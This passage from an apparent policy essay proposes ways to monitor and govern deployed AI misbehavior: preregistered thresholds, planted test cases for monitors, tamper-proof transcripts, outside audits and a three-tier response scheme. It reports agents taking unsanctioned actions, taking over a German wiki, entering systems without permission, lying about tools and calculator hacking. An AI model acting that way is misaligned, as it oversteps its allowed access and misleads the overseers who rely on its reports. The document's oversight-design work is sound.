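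Preregistration limits these choices. Before release, the developer would publish its categories, denominators, monitor versions, sample sizes and thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organizations define how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and that they recalibrate monitoring thresholds regularly and after major changes to the system. Recalibration is sensible, but it lets a developer raise a threshold it is about to cross. The developer should apply the old and new thresholds together for a while and publish both results.

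Developers are still far from setting quantitative thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on this measure. The framework listed unexpected patterns of use after deployment as a key risk but didn't specify what level would trigger a response.

A registered plan needs a minimum amount of monitoring, or the developer could comply with it by checking only a tiny sample. It would also be useful to require the developer to plant known examples of misbehavior among the turns that the monitor reads. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted examples, its sensitivity would be between about 82% and 95% for examples of that kind. The developer would have to regularly plant new examples chosen by people who didn't build the monitor.

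A service must also preserve its records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can later edit. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, but the same precaution in production would let an auditor recalculate a misbehavior rate months later. Storing users' conversations for that long would raise privacy concerns, so a service might keep a small random sample with identifying details removed.

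Outside audits have already found things developers hadn't disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They could do this because the agents had written to a public website.

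In the record that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, the only incident report with a figure for exposure came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 evaluation runs. An auditor of a public service would likewise need the total number of turns, and permission to draw its own random sample and label it with its own monitor. If the developer selected the sample, the auditor could confirm the labels but not the rate.

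### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The operator of the illustrative service could combine these approaches by sorting misbehavior into tiers by severity. The figures below are only examples, and a real operator would need to justify its own.

| Tier | Example | Trigger | First response | Condition for lifting restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grave | An agent enters computer systems without permission | One credible incident | Stop the session; suspend the feature unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The operator has fixed the cause and an outside reviewer agrees |
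| 2. Serious | Unsafe help with self-harm | 95% upper bound above 5 per 100,000 turns, or an estimated total above 50,000 incidents a day | Investigate within two days and add safeguards to similar conversations | Both measures stay below their limits for four weeks |
| 3. Common | Lying about tools | At least twice the previous model's rate or a reference rate fixed for the year, with a rise of at least 10 per 100,000 turns that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 comparisons | Investigate within a week and publish the result | The operator has explained the rise and reduced the rate, or publicly justified keeping it |

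Tier 1 has to remain narrow. If its monitor wrongly flags one turn in 100 million, staff will receive ten false alerts a day. If it flags one in a million, they will receive 1,000, and if each takes half an hour to review, about 20 will be under review at any moment. Staff would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly. The operator could reduce the load by checking only agents with access to outside systems.

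For example, tier 2 would require GPT-5.4's operator to investigate unsafe help with self-harm. The measured rate was 3.7 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% upper bound of 5.2, which is high enough to trigger an investigation. If the operator labeled three times as many turns and found the same rate, the upper bound would fall to 4.5 and the trigger would no longer apply.

The limit of 5 such incidents per 100,000 turns is close to the rate GPT-5.4 achieved, so an operator could adopt it immediately and then lower it on a published schedule. It doesn't imply that 50,000 incidents a day are acceptable. The daily cap of 50,000 would also tighten automatically as use grew. If use doubled to 2 billion turns a day, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean 74,000 incidents, and the operator would have to cut the rate by about a third to stay within the cap.

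In tier 3, calculator hacking and lying about tools would both trigger an investigation. If the operator found that lying about tools had tripled only because users were asking for more work that required tools, it could keep the model in service, but it would have to publish that explanation and the count of 2.1 million incidents a day.
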